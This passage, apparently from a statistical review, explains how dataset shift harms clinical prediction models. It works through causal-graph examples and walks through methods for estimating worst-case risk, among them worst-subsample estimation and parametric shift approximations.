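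A different problem arises when the model has errors that hardly mattered for the training population. Thams and colleagues analyse a case in which X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, Y equals f₀(X) plus independent noise, and the shift moves the mean of X by δ. Under squared-error loss, the risk is the variance of the noise plus the average squared difference between f₀(X) and the prediction. If the model is wrong by the same amount everywhere, the shift does not change the risk.

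For a less fortunate case, let f₀(x) = x² and fit a straight line. Because the curve is symmetric around the training mean, the best line is flat, at a height of 1. The average squared difference is then

δ⁴ + 4δ² + 2

which is 2 in training, 7 when the mean moves by 1 and 34 when it moves by 2. The mechanism that produces Y has not changed at all. A move of 2 also puts half of the new inputs above 2, where fewer than 2.5% of the training inputs lay. A more flexible model could have fitted the curve, but it would have had few examples from which to learn its shape in that region.

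A change in how a hospital measures a cause can harm a model, because the recorded value then means something different. Butler and colleagues mention the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in oncology, where more sensitive diagnostic tools move patients between disease stages although nobody's health or treatment has changed. Suppose 90 of 100 patients recorded as having early cancer survive, and 50 of 100 recorded as having advanced cancer survive. A better scanner then finds hidden spread in 20 of the early group, 14 of whom will survive, so doctors reclassify those 20 as advanced. Survival is now 76 out of 80, or 95%, in the early group and 64 out of 120, or 53%, in the advanced group. Both rates have risen, but the total number of survivors is still 140. A model that predicts survival from the recorded stage would now be too pessimistic about both groups, even though the actual extent of the cancer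 affects survival as it did before.

### An effect of Y

If an input is an effect of Y, changing its mechanism changes P(X | Y) and usually P(Y | X) as well. The harm to the model depends on how heavily it relies on that input. The clinic has two such inputs, the test order and the test result. If a faulty batch of reagents turned every result into random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, accuracy would fall from 0.748 to 0.694. If instead the results stayed reliable but doctors tested half of the sick and half of the healthy, accuracy would fall further, to 0.560.

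In photographs of moles, ink on the skin could have the same role as the test order. Suppose dermatologists circle suspicious moles with a surgical pen before photographing them. Malignant moles look suspicious more often, so ink is a downstream effect of melanoma, and a melanoma classifier trained on the photographs can lower its training error by treating ink as evidence of cancer. Ink would then raise the predicted risk for harmless moles at a clinic that circles every mole. The classifier could also miss melanomas at a clinic that never uses ink, because it would lose a signal it relied on.

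The moles themselves could have the same biology and appearance at all three clinics. A developer could test whether the model relies on ink markings by photographing the same moles with and without ink, because any difference in the predictions could then come only from the markings or from small differences between the photographs.

### A confounder

A confounder can harm a model's performance when its distribution changes or when its effect on an input changes. In the catheter example the distribution changed, and the model from hospital A predicted a 30% probability of infection at hospital B, where the actual rate was 50%. Under squared-error loss, the model's risk is 0.21 at A and 0.29 at B. A model that correctly predicted 50% would have a risk of 0.25 at B, so half of the increase comes from the outdated prediction. The other half comes from the fact that an outcome with a probability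 of 50% is harder to predict than one with a probability of 30%. Adding severity to the inputs would remove the outdated prediction, but the model's risk could still differ between the hospitals because they have different patients.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a confounder that developers create when they pool data from several sources. The source Z affects a document's text X, for instance through local acronyms, and is also related to the label Y. *Provenance shift* is a change in P(Y | Z) between training and use while the arrows of the graph stay the same. In one hypothetical example, a model detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. During training, one site supplies notes that staff selected because they were likely to contain such mentions. In use, that site sends its ordinary notes, and the model overestimates substance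 abuse in them.

In the graph, the mechanism that changes is the one linking the source to the label. The harm reaches the model through features of the text that reveal the source. If W stands for features that carry no other information about the label, then

P(Y | W) = Σ_z P(Y | z) P(z | W)

A local acronym may identify the site z just as reliably after the shift, so P(z | W) is unchanged. But the model has also learned the old P(Y | z), which no longer holds.

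Tan and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018, on samples they drew so that source and label were strongly associated. About 20% of the training documents from one source had a positive label, compared with about 80% from the other. The shifted test set reversed these proportions. In both sets, half of all documents were positive and half came from each source, so neither a change in overall prevalence nor a change in the mix of sources could explain the results.

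They report worst-group accuracy, apparently the accuracy on whichever source the model handles worse. After the shift, standard training gave these figures:

- 0.83 for detecting drug abuse in notes from two institutions;
- 0.37 for predicting death in hospital from notes, where the "source" was the route of admission;
- 0.51 for detecting hate speech in a mixture of computer-generated text and posts from a white supremacist forum.

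On all three tasks, accuracy was higher throughout training on test data that kept the training data's association between source and label. When Tan and colleagues discarded training documents until source and label were unrelated, accuracy on the shifted data rose to 0.87, 0.47 and 0.61 respectively, which is further evidence that the association caused the gap. Accuracy on hospital deaths was still below one half, so this change was far from a complete remedy.

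Such a loss can occur even if documents with a given source and label look the same as before. For example, a hypothetical model might correctly classify 95% of one source's negative documents and 50% of its positive ones. When 20% of that source's documents are positive, the model's accuracy on the source is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. When 80% are positive, it is 0.59. Accuracy falls because the shift increases the share of documents from the group the model classifies poorly, as the new ordering policy did at the clinic.

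This arithmetic may also explain why the strength of the association predicted performance so well. When Tan and colleagues varied it across test sets, a linear fit explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three tasks. Accuracy on data resembling the training set poorly predicted accuracy after the shift. However, the samples were deliberately constructed with two sources and two labels, and a complete reversal between sources is more extreme than many real changes would be.

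### Selection into the data

Selection can create a misleading association, as it did in the heart failure example. In one version of Subbaswamy and Saria's meningitis example, a local facility for chronic conditions treats many patients who take beta blockers. Those patients seldom come to the hospital unless they have something else, such as meningitis, so the hospital's records contain too few people who take beta blockers but don't have meningitis.

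Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have meningitis, and one in five patients takes beta blockers, whether or not they have meningitis. The hospital's records omit 135 of the 180 patients who take beta blockers and do not have meningitis. Among recorded patients, 20 of the 65 on beta blockers have meningitis (31%), compared with 80 of the 800 others (10%). A model trained on these records would therefore assign a higher risk of meningitis to patients on beta blockers. At a hospital with no such facility nearby, the true rate would be 10% for both groups.

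P(Y | X) differs between the hospitals, but whether this harms anyone depends on how doctors use the prediction. If beta blockers were the only input and doctors investigated patients with a predicted risk above 50%, they would investigate nobody at either hospital, and the false association would have no effect on care. With a threshold of 20%, doctors at the second hospital would investigate every patient on beta blockers, nine out of ten of them unnecessarily. A loss function that scores the probabilities themselves would show an error at either threshold.

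Selection does not affect every association. Subbaswamy and Saria point out that meningitis and beta blockers lower blood pressure in the same way inside and outside the hospital's records. But a model trained on beta blockers and blood pressure together will learn this stable relationship mixed with the one that selection created.

### Y's own mechanism

A change in Y's mechanism alters P(Y | X) whatever the inputs, but the amount of harm varies. A new treatment that reduced every patient's risk from, say, 10% to 9% would leave most predictions nearly right. A change in the definition of the outcome can be much worse, because patients with the same inputs as before now get different labels.

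Butler and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which had no diagnosis code of its own in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, until April 2020. Hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model that predicted recorded diagnoses would have learned labels that became out of date when the new code was introduced, even for patients with the same illness and symptoms.

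Suppose the clinic adopts a stricter definition of the disease that relabels half of the sick patients as healthy, and these patients have the same pattern of test orders and results as those still counted as sick. Prevalence falls to 25%. The model still classifies 68% of the relabelled patients as sick, which is now an error, so its accuracy drops to 0.657. If prevalence had fallen to 25% because the disease had become rarer, accuracy would have risen to 0.781. Prevalence alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm. The new definition leaves the inputs unchanged, whereas a rarer disease would have reduced the testing rate.

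In a simulation, researchers can change one part of a causal graph at a time. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates a continuous stream of records from a causal graph and alters the graph at chosen moments. The program produces covariate shift by changing the distributions of variables that have no parents. It produces what the paper calls a distributional shift by changing the functions that connect variables, including the one that sets the target. A "severe" shift swaps two classes of the target. If the outcome is binary, a complete swap changes an accuracy of *a* to 1 − *a*, so the clinic model's accuracy would fall from 0.748 to 0.252.

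Barboza and colleagues ran seven learning methods on several simulated streams. In two small datasets, each with five inputs, a covariate shift after 500 records caused no visible drop in accuracy. Accuracy tended to fall after later changes to the functions and recovered gradually as the methods learned from new records. In the larger simulations, randomly chosen changes varied in their effects, and some did little harm.

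One method, an adaptation of the pretrained model TabPFN, made predictions using up to 1,000 recent records, while each phase of the small datasets lasted for 500. After both the covariate shift and the first distributional shift, it was therefore using a mixture of records from before and after the change. It continued to perform well after the covariate shift, which changed only the distribution of the inputs, so the old records were still useful. Its accuracy fell after the distributional shift because the relationship between inputs and target had changed, which made the old records misleading.

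This fits the reasoning from causal graphs but is limited evidence about a model that nobody updates. The learning methods received new labelled records throughout, and Barboza and colleagues plotted accuracy over a moving window of 100 records, which could hide a brief drop. Every input in the small graph was a direct or indirect cause of the target, so the covariate shift could not do harm through an unstable effect of the target. A fixed model that fits poorly outside its training range, like the straight line fitted to x², could have failed under the same change.

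## How do you estimate worst-case risk from one site's data?

We can calculate the accuracies in the clinic example with a formula because the example specifies every mechanism. A developer with real records has no such formula and often has data from only one hospital. But even if that hospital's doctors test most sick patients, its records include some sick patients who weren't tested and some healthy ones who were. A hospital with a different policy for ordering tests would see the same kinds of patient in different proportions, so a suitable subsample of the first hospital's records can stand in for the second's.

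Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, turned this idea into a method for estimating the worst-case risk of a fixed model. The method needs labelled data that was not used to train the model, a loss function, and a choice of which mechanism may change.

### The worst subsample

The analyst sorts the variables into three sets:

- Z, the *immutable* variables, whose distribution stays the same;
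- W, the *mutable* variables, whose distribution given Z may change;
- V, all the other variables.

Z can include the outcome as well as inputs to the model. The joint distribution is

P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) P(W | Z) P(Z)

and a shift replaces only the middle factor, P(W | Z), with some Q(W | Z). In the clinic, Z is the disease Y, W is the test order O, and V is the result L.

The analyst then chooses a proportion p, which Subbaswamy and colleagues write as 1 − α. The *worst subsample* is the fraction p of the data with the highest average loss, subject to two rules. Selection can depend only on W and Z, and Z must have the same distribution in the subsample as in the full data. Let μ(W, Z) be the average loss among patients with given values of W and Z, and let h(W, Z), between 0 and 1, be the share of those patients that the subsample keeps. The worst-case risk is

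R_p = max over h of (1/p) E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)], subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = p for every value of Z

The constraint requires the subsample to keep the same fraction of every group defined by Z. The objective uses the average loss μ because a new ordering policy can change who gets a test but can't select the patients whose results happen to be misleading.

Suppose the clinic has records for 1,000 patients, and doctors tested 366 of the 500 sick patients and 134 of the 500 healthy ones. At p = 0.8, the subsample must contain 400 sick and 400 healthy patients. The model is wrong about every untested sick patient, so the worst subsample includes all 134 of them, plus 266 tested sick patients. It also includes all 134 tested healthy patients and 266 untested ones. The model is right about 266 × 0.933 ≈ 248 of the sick patients and 134 × 0.309 + 266 ≈ 307 of the healthy ones, so its accuracy is 555/800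 ≈ 0.694.

| Proportion p | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.748 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 34% | 0.694 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54% | 0.530 |
| 0.269 or less | 0% | 100% | 0.154 |

The proportion p limits how far the policy can move. Even if the subsample keeps every member of a group, that group's share grows only by a factor of 1/p, so Q(W | Z) cannot exceed P(W | Z)/p. At p = 0.8 the factor is 1.25, and the proportion of healthy patients who get a test can rise from 26.9% to at most 33.6%. Once p falls to 0.269, the limit no longer rules out the worst policy, in which doctors test only the healthy.

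### Changing one mechanism instead of the whole distribution

*Distributionally robust optimisation* trains a model to minimise its worst-case risk over an uncertainty set, often all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Subbaswamy and colleagues use the same kind of set to evaluate an existing model. They measure distance as the logarithm of the largest ratio of new to old probabilities, and limit it to log(1/p). Earlier methods usually let the entire joint distribution or the input distribution change, whereas theirs can vary one conditional distribution and hold the rest fixed.

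At the clinic, the model is wrong about 25.2% of patients. If the joint distribution can change, the worst subsample of that size could consist entirely of these errors and have an accuracy of zero, even though no ordering policy could produce that result.

An analysis of covariate shift, by contrast, can underestimate the risk because it assumes that P(Y | O, L) stays fixed. The model chooses the more probable diagnosis for every combination of O and L, so under that assumption it could never be wrong more than half the time, however small the subsample. The analysis would therefore miss the accuracy of 0.154 under a policy of testing only healthy patients.

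Subbaswamy and colleagues show a related difference with a real diagnostic model. At a proportion of 0.6, the worst covariate shift substantially changed the distribution of patients' ages, while the worst change in test ordering left it unchanged.

A change in P(W | Z) does not always correspond to a change of policy. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that it does for a single variable W when there are no unobserved confounders and Z contains every variable that is not an effect of W. Z must include the direct causes of W and can include other variables that come before W in the causal order. If there are unobserved confounders, Z may also need variables that share hidden causes with W, and the direct causes of those variables.

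Mistakes in choosing Z can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose an analyst leaves disease out of Z and treats O as the only mutable variable. At p = 0.5, the worst subsample consists of all the untested patients, and the model's accuracy on them is 0.731. But only 27% of these patients are sick. A clinic that stopped testing would still have a prevalence of 50%, and the model's accuracy there would be 0.500.

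Another analyst might include the test result, L, in Z alongside disease. Since L = 0 for untested patients, fixing the distribution of L also fixes the number of tests. The method would then give an accuracy of 0.748 at every proportion, as if test ordering did not matter.

### From the objective to an estimate

The clinic's patients fall into four groups, so the worst subsample is easy to find by hand. Real records contain continuous variables such as age, and there may be only one patient with a given combination of values. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore use an equivalent *dual* formula, which replaces the search over selection rules with a search over cut-offs:

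R_p = E[(μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊ / p + η(Z)]

Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The function η(Z) is a cut-off on the average loss μ, with a proportion p of the patients who share the same Z above it. It is a conditional quantile of μ, and it is also the function of Z that minimizes the right-hand side.

At p = 0.8, the clinic's cut-offs are 0.067 for the sick and 0 for the healthy. The formula gives 0.067 + 0.269 × (1 − 0.067)/0.8 = 0.381 for the sick and 0.269 × 0.691/0.8 = 0.232 for the healthy. The average risk is 0.306, which is an accuracy of 0.694, as before.

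With real data, the analyst has to estimate both functions. A machine-learning model that predicts the loss from W and Z gives an estimate μ̂, and quantile regression on those predictions gives η̂. Inserting both into the formula gives a *plug-in* estimate, which can be badly biased. Flexible learning methods often pull extreme predictions towards the average to avoid overfitting, but worst-case risk depends on the extreme losses. For example, if μ̂ is 0.9 for untested sick patients when the true value is 1, the plug-in risk at p = 0.5 is 0.443 instead of 0.470.

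The *debiased* estimator adds a correction based on the losses that the model actually incurred. Let ĥ_i be 1 if patient i's predicted loss is above the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

R̂_p = average over patients of [(μ̂_i − η̂_i)₊ / p + η̂_i + ĥ_i (ℓ_i − μ̂_i) / p]

The last term compares the actual loss with the predicted loss for the selected patients. In the example, untested sick patients make up 13.4% of the data and have an average gap of 0.1. The correction is therefore 0.134 × 0.1/0.5 ≈ 0.027, which brings the risk back to 0.470.

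The predicted losses cancel when the terms are collected:

R̂_p = average over patients of [ĥ_i ℓ_i / p + η̂_i (1 − ĥ_i / p)]

The first part is the actual loss in the selected subsample, and the second averages to zero if ĥ selects the right proportion at each value of Z. The predictions therefore matter mainly for deciding whom to select. A small error in μ̂ swaps a few patients near the cut-off, who have nearly the same average loss, so it barely affects the estimate. A large error can lead to selecting the wrong patients. If the selection still keeps the right proportion at each value of Z, the estimate will tend to be too low, because no permitted subsample has a higher risk than the worst one.

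The method also uses *cross-fitting*. The analyst divides the data into K parts, estimates μ and η on all but one of them, and calculates the formula on the part left out. The analyst repeats this for each part and averages the results. This prevents the subsample from being chosen using losses that a flexible model has memorised.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the error of R̂_p shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N patients, the same rate as if μ and η were known in advance. The estimates of μ and η can converge more slowly, as long as their errors shrink faster than N^(−1/3). For large samples, R̂_p is approximately normal, so a 95% confidence interval is R̂_p ± 1.96 σ̂/√N, where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the individual terms. If the estimates of μ and η never converge to the true functions, R̂_p may be wrong however much data there is. If they converge too slowly,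 R̂_p may still approach the right answer, but the interval can be misleading.

The theorem also assumes that μ varies smoothly around the cut-off, which is false when W is a yes-or-no variable. At p = 0.8 in the clinic, all 366 tested sick patients are tied at the cut-off. The method breaks such ties by adding a random number between 0 and ε to each predicted loss, which changes the worst-case risk by at most ε. Subbaswamy and colleagues used an ε of 0.00001 in their hospital study.

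In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) develop a similar method for subpopulations defined by chosen attributes, without a set of immutable variables. They dispute the theorem, arguing that Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria treat the cut-off as a separate quantity but do not correct for errors in it. They also argue that the proof cites an optimisation theorem that does not apply.

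A direct calculation suggests that the estimator can be debiased in the intended sense, even if the published proof needs repair. To first order, an error in η̂ changes the expected estimate by E[(1 − h/p)(η̂ − η)], which is zero because h keeps a proportion p of patients at every value of Z. An error in μ̂ also has no first-order effect, because it only changes which patients at the cut-off are kept.

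More recent papers apply the same kind of correction to related problems. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses it to test which subgroups have a large drop in model performance, because plug-in estimates don't give valid tests there. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) uses cross-fitted, corrected estimates to transfer quantities from a clinical trial to a target population. These papers further support the statistical technique, but they don't show whether a worst-case estimate from one hospital predicts what will happen at another.

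### The two-hospital sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested such a prediction on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had records of 278,947 emergency department encounters at Hospital A, 2.1% of which involved sepsis. They set aside 10,000 patients for evaluation and used the rest for training. The model was a random forest with 17 inputs drawn from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics.

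The mutable variable was which tests doctors ordered, and the immutable variables were demographics and whether the patient had sepsis. The important test was lactate, which doctors ordered in 11% of encounters at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, another hospital in the same network. The two hospitals ordered white blood cell counts at almost the same rate and had patients of similar ages. Hospital B supplied 96,574 encounters, with a sepsis prevalence of 2.8%.

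As the proportion fell, the estimated worst-case accuracy fell and the ordering rate in the worst subsample rose. At a proportion of 0.39, the ordering rate reached Hospital B's 23%. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy at Hospital B was close to the estimate at 0.39 and well within that estimate's 95% confidence interval.

This result is encouraging, particularly because the estimate required only one fact about Hospital B, its ordering rate. But it compares only two hospitals in one network. The worst-case accuracy is also a lower limit, so the method would have passed the test even if Hospital B's accuracy had been much higher. The close match could mean that Hospital B's policy was nearly the worst possible for a shift of its size, or that something else also reduced accuracy. For example, a model that never diagnosed sepsis would have an accuracy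 of 97.9% at Hospital A and 97.2% at Hospital B, purely because sepsis is more common at Hospital B.

Matching the ordering rate will not always identify a suitable proportion. In the clinic's worst subsample, the drop in tests for sick patients equals the rise in tests for healthy patients, so the overall ordering rate is 50% at every proportion. No proportion would match a clinic that ordered tests for 36% of its patients.

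The choice of Z could also affect the result. In the sepsis study's graph, test ordering depends on sepsis and demographics but not on vital signs. If doctors order lactate partly because a patient's heart rate is high, then selecting more patients with a lactate test also selects more patients with a high heart rate, even though a new ordering policy would not make high heart rates more common.

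### Comparing models when disease is rare

The same method can compare models. Subbaswamy and colleagues trained a second random forest that was meant to be stable under changes in test ordering, and evaluated each model on its own worst subsamples. The second model's advantage grew as the proportion fell and was statistically significant at proportions of 0.1 and below.

They also compared the original model with qSOFA, a simple warning score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They calculated the accuracy of both on the original model's worst subsamples, which should put that model at a disadvantage. It was still more accurate than qSOFA at every proportion, and they concluded that it was safe relative to the standard of care under various ordering patterns.

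That conclusion is too strong for a comparison based on accuracy. Because disease status is immutable, every subsample has a sepsis prevalence of about 2.1%. An ordering policy that made the model miss every case could therefore lower accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points through those missed cases. A hypothetical warning score that detects 60% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients has an accuracy of 0.021 × 0.6 + 0.979 × 0.9 ≈ 89%, well below the 97.9% of a model that never raises an alarm. The method works with other loss functions, so an evaluator could give missed cases more weight or analyse the patients with sepsis separately.

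The study also examined which test-ordering policies made the model perform worse. In smaller worst-case subsamples, sepsis was less strongly correlated with having a test. Subbaswamy and colleagues infer that the model will do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, which could be the basis for a warning label. They add that even doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly. The total number of errors therefore changed little, but the number of missed sepsis cases could still have changed a lot.

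Small subsamples make all of these results less certain. At 2.1% prevalence, the 10,000 evaluation patients include about 210 with sepsis. A subsample with a proportion p of 0.39 has about 82 of them, and one with p of 0.1 has about 21. The variance formula for R̂_p contains the factor 1/p², and the study's confidence intervals widened as p fell.

### Choosing the proportion

One hospital's records don't determine how different the next hospital will be, so the analyst has to choose p on other grounds. Thams and colleagues object that even moderate values of p can allow implausible test-ordering policies, such as testing only healthy patients. They consider the worst-subsample approach complementary to their own, which limits specific parameters of the ordering policy.

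The estimate can be pessimistic at larger proportions too. At the clinic where doctors test 36% of patients regardless of disease, the model's accuracy is 0.544. The estimate covers this policy only if p is 0.42 or lower, and at p = 0.42 the worst-case accuracy is 0.447. That worst case is a policy in which doctors test 36% of the sick and 64% of the healthy.

Li and colleagues suggest basing the proportion on the smallest group that the model must serve well. In data on patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, they use the least represented racial group among people aged 50 or over, which makes up about 5% of the sample. This makes sense when the concern is fairness between groups of patients, but it doesn't translate easily into a limit on changes in test ordering.

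They also suggest setting a maximum acceptable loss and finding the smallest proportion at which the worst case still meets it. They call this proportion a *certificate of robustness*. If the clinic requires an accuracy of at least 0.6, the proportion is about 0.60, and the worst case is a policy where doctors test 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy. The developer can then ask clinicians whether any likely site would have a policy this bad, which is easier to answer than an abstract question about proportions.

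You can also examine who is in the worst subsample. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) do this in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* for a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate. Their data covered 60,998 encounters at five hospitals. They let the mix of patients change according to 91 characteristics, mostly existing illnesses, so the shift is in the population rather than in one conditional mechanism.

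The model's AUROC fell from 0.986 in the full data to 0.919 in the worst 5%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher predicted risk than one who does not. A rule-learning program then described the patients in the worst 10% and found 13 subgroups with poor performance. The lowest AUROC was 0.81, for 562 patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease. An exhaustive search over pairs of characteristics found 748 poorly performing subgroups, including all 13.

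Such descriptions can help improve the model. When the researchers retrained it with more patients from a poorly performing subgroup, its AUROC improved both for that subgroup and overall. Some of the original performance gap may have had a different cause, since ranking patients by risk is harder when all of them are seriously ill.

### Situations absent from the data

A subsample can make rare situations common, but it cannot include situations that are missing from the original data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using emergency department records to predict how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events occur that cannot occur in an emergency department.

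This limit can make a worst-case estimate much too optimistic. Suppose the evaluation data for the clinic model came from a site where doctors tested every sick patient and 27% of the healthy. No subsample would contain an untested sick patient, so the estimated accuracy could never fall below (0.933 + 0.309)/2 = 0.621. But the model is wrong about every untested sick patient. A confidence interval around 0.621 would not reveal this, because it measures uncertainty only about the kinds of patient in the data.

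If a few sick patients had gone untested, the estimate could in principle include them, but it might still be too low. The learning method that estimates μ may treat a small group of patients with very high losses like the more numerous patients around them. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that this can cause the method to underestimate the worst-case risk at small proportions unless the dataset is large.

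Estimating worst-case risk under a shift not seen in the data requires assumptions about the shift's size and form. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) analyses linear models under shifts in directions that did not vary in the training data. Once these shifts are strong enough, the worst-case risk of every predictor in the comparison grows linearly with their strength. It grows more slowly for a predictor that ignores those directions, and it can grow especially fast for ordinary least squares when there is strong confounding along them. The strength of the shift has to be estimated from outside knowledge, because the training data contain no examples of it.

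## How do you find the smallest plausible change that does the most damage?

The worst 20% subsample of the clinic's records represents a policy of testing only healthy patients, and the analyst can exclude that policy only by choosing a larger proportion. Thams and colleagues instead describe the change in doctors' habits using a formula with a few adjustable numbers. The analyst sets limits on those numbers and searches within those limits for the change that raises the model's risk the most.

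### Adding a shift to a mechanism

In the clinic, the log-odds that a doctor orders a test are η(Y) = −1 + 2Y. After a shift they become

η(Y) + s(Y; δ)

Here s is the *shift function*, which is zero when δ = 0. With s = δ, the log-odds rise or fall by the same amount for everyone. With s = δ₀(1 − Y) + δ₁Y, testing can change separately for healthy patients (δ₀) and sick ones (δ₁). A *parametric robustness set* contains one distribution for each permitted value of δ, with all other mechanisms unchanged. The analyst can also shift several mechanisms at once, such as ordering habits and patients' ages, using a separate part of δ for each.

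Log-odds provide a common scale for rare and frequent events. Thams and colleagues compare an event with probability 0.0001 to one with probability 0.6. Adding 0.1 to both probabilities would make the first event a thousand times more common and the second only a sixth more common. Adding 0.5 to both log-odds raises the probabilities to about 0.00016 and 0.71, which are more comparable changes. Clinicians don't need to think in log-odds, because for a uniform shift each achievable overall testing rate corresponds to exactly one δ. They can name a plausible fall in the testing rate, such as from 20% to 15%, and a computer can find the matching δ.

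The method works for any mechanism of the form

P(W | Z) = g(W) exp(η(Z)ᵀT(W) − h(η(Z)))

where W is the variable that shifts, Z contains its parents, and h makes the probabilities sum to one. This *conditional exponential family* includes every distribution of a yes-or-no or categorical variable, so it places no restriction on test ordering. For continuous variables it is a real restriction, although it covers the normal and gamma distributions. The usual shift for a normal variable moves its mean. If the variance is 1 in one group and 0.001 in another, moving both means by 1 is a change of one standard deviation in the first group and about 32 in the second. An alternative is to move each mean in proportion to the group's variance.

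A shift function can also add an arrow to the graph. Suppose doctors at the first clinic ignore a patient's age A when ordering tests. The term δA represents a second clinic where doctors consider age. The new arrow must not create a cycle, so the shift cannot make test ordering depend on the result of the same test.

### Reweighting and its variance

A new ordering policy changes how common each kind of patient is in the records but not what the model does with them. The risk after the shift is therefore a weighted average of the original losses:

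R_δ = E[w_δ ℓ], with w_δ = P_δ(O | Y) / P(O | Y) = e^(sO) (1 + e^η) / (1 + e^(η+s))

This way of estimating R_δ is called *importance sampling*. If the log-odds of testing rise by 1 for everyone, the weights are 1.20 for tested sick patients, 0.44 for untested sick patients, 1.86 for tested healthy patients and 0.68 for untested healthy patients. The weighted risk is 0.262, which equals the true risk under that policy.

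These weights cannot become very large. A tested healthy patient's weight never exceeds 1/0.269 ≈ 3.7, because even testing every healthy patient would only raise the rate from 26.9% to 100%. But if a normal variable's mean moves from 0 to δ and its variance stays at 1, the weight is exp(δX − δ²/2), which has no upper limit. At δ = 3, a patient at the old mean has a weight of 0.01, and a patient three standard deviations above it has a weight of 90. Half of the new population lies above that point, but only about one in 740 of the original patients does, so with 1,000 records the estimate depends mostly on one or two people.

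Thams and colleagues calculate the variance of two methods for a simple case where the loss is X itself. With n records, importance sampling has a variance of [e^(δ²)(1 + 4δ²) − δ²]/n, which is about 924/n at δ = 2 and 300,000/n at δ = 3. Their alternative, a second-order approximation, has variances of 81/n and 350/n at the same values of δ.

Weights can also become extreme when many yes-or-no variables shift together, because the weights multiply. The worst shift is also harder to find in this case, because the analyst has to maximise a noisy function of many parameters, and the function may have several peaks.

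### The second-order approximation

For small shifts, the risk is close to a quadratic function of δ:

R_δ ≈ R₀ + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The *shift gradient* g is the slope of the risk at δ = 0, and the *shift Hessian* H is its curvature there. Thams and colleagues prove that both are covariances under the original distribution. For a yes-or-no variable W and a uniform shift, let ε = W − E[W | Z]. Then

g = E[cov(ℓ, W | Z)] and H = E[cov(ℓ, ε² | Z)]

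The slope is a covariance because increasing δ moves patients from W = 0 to W = 1. The risk rises if, among patients with the same Z, those with W = 1 tend to have higher losses. To estimate g, the analyst fits one regression to predict the loss from Z and another to predict W from Z, then multiplies the two residuals for each patient and averages the products. Averaging the product of the loss residual and ε² instead gives an estimate of H. The analyst needs the model's losses but not the model itself, and doesn't have to estimate any weights.

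At the clinic, W is the test order and Z is the disease. Among sick patients, the average loss is 0.067 with a test and 1 without one, so the covariance is 0.731 × 0.269 × (0.067 − 1) = −0.183. Among healthy patients, it is 0.269 × 0.731 × 0.691 = 0.136. The two groups are equally large, so g is the average, −0.024. The same calculation with ε² gives H = 0.074. For a uniform shift d,

R(d) ≈ 0.252 − 0.024d + 0.037d²

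| Shift d | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Approximate risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 5% | 0.447 | 0.391 |
| −1 | 50% | 12% | 0.313 | 0.308 |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 0.265 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 0.352 | 0.308 |

For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the quadratic approximation correctly identifies the largest decrease in testing as the worst case. But it overstates the increase in risk, giving 0.195 instead of 0.139, because it keeps rising while the true risk levels off at 0.5 as testing disappears.

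### Searching in several directions at once

With several parameters, the analyst needs a limit on the overall size of the shift. Thams and colleagues use the length of the vector δ, the square root of the sum of its squared components, and require it to be at most a *radius* λ. Maximising a quadratic function within this limit is called the *trust region problem*. Standard algorithms solve it efficiently even if the function has more than one peak. When the worst shift lies on the boundary, it usually has the form

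δ = (νI − H)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and the number ν is larger than every eigenvalue of H. The search over many parameters becomes a search for a single number ν that gives δ the length λ.

For example, suppose testing at the clinic can change separately for healthy and sick patients, with λ = 1. The shift gradient is 0.068 for the healthy and −0.092 for the sick. The corresponding entries of H are 0.031 and 0.042, and the rest are zero. Setting ν to about 0.153 gives δ₀ = 0.56 and δ₁ = −0.83. Doctors then test 39% of the healthy and 54% of the sick, which gives an approximate risk of 0.385 and a true risk of 0.382. A uniform decrease of the same length would raise the true risk only to 0.286, so the direction of a shift can matter as much as its size.

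The limit can differ by direction. The algorithms work with any single quadratic constraint, so the analyst can, for example, allow larger changes in ordering habits than in patient age.

### How wrong the approximation can be

Thams and colleagues bound the error for a uniform shift in one mechanism. Let H(δ) be the curvature of the risk at δ, and let ρ(M) be the largest absolute eigenvalue of a matrix M. Then

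|R_δ − approximation| ≤ ½ ‖δ‖² × max over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ρ(H(tδ) − H(0))

The error is at most half the squared size of the shift times the largest change in curvature between no shift and the full shift. For the clinic at d = −2, the curvature falls from 0.074 to −0.028, so the bound is ½ × 4 × 0.102 = 0.204. The actual error is 0.056. With real records, the bound is hard to use as a guarantee because the analyst would need to know the curvature under shifted distributions. It also leaves out the sampling error in g and H.

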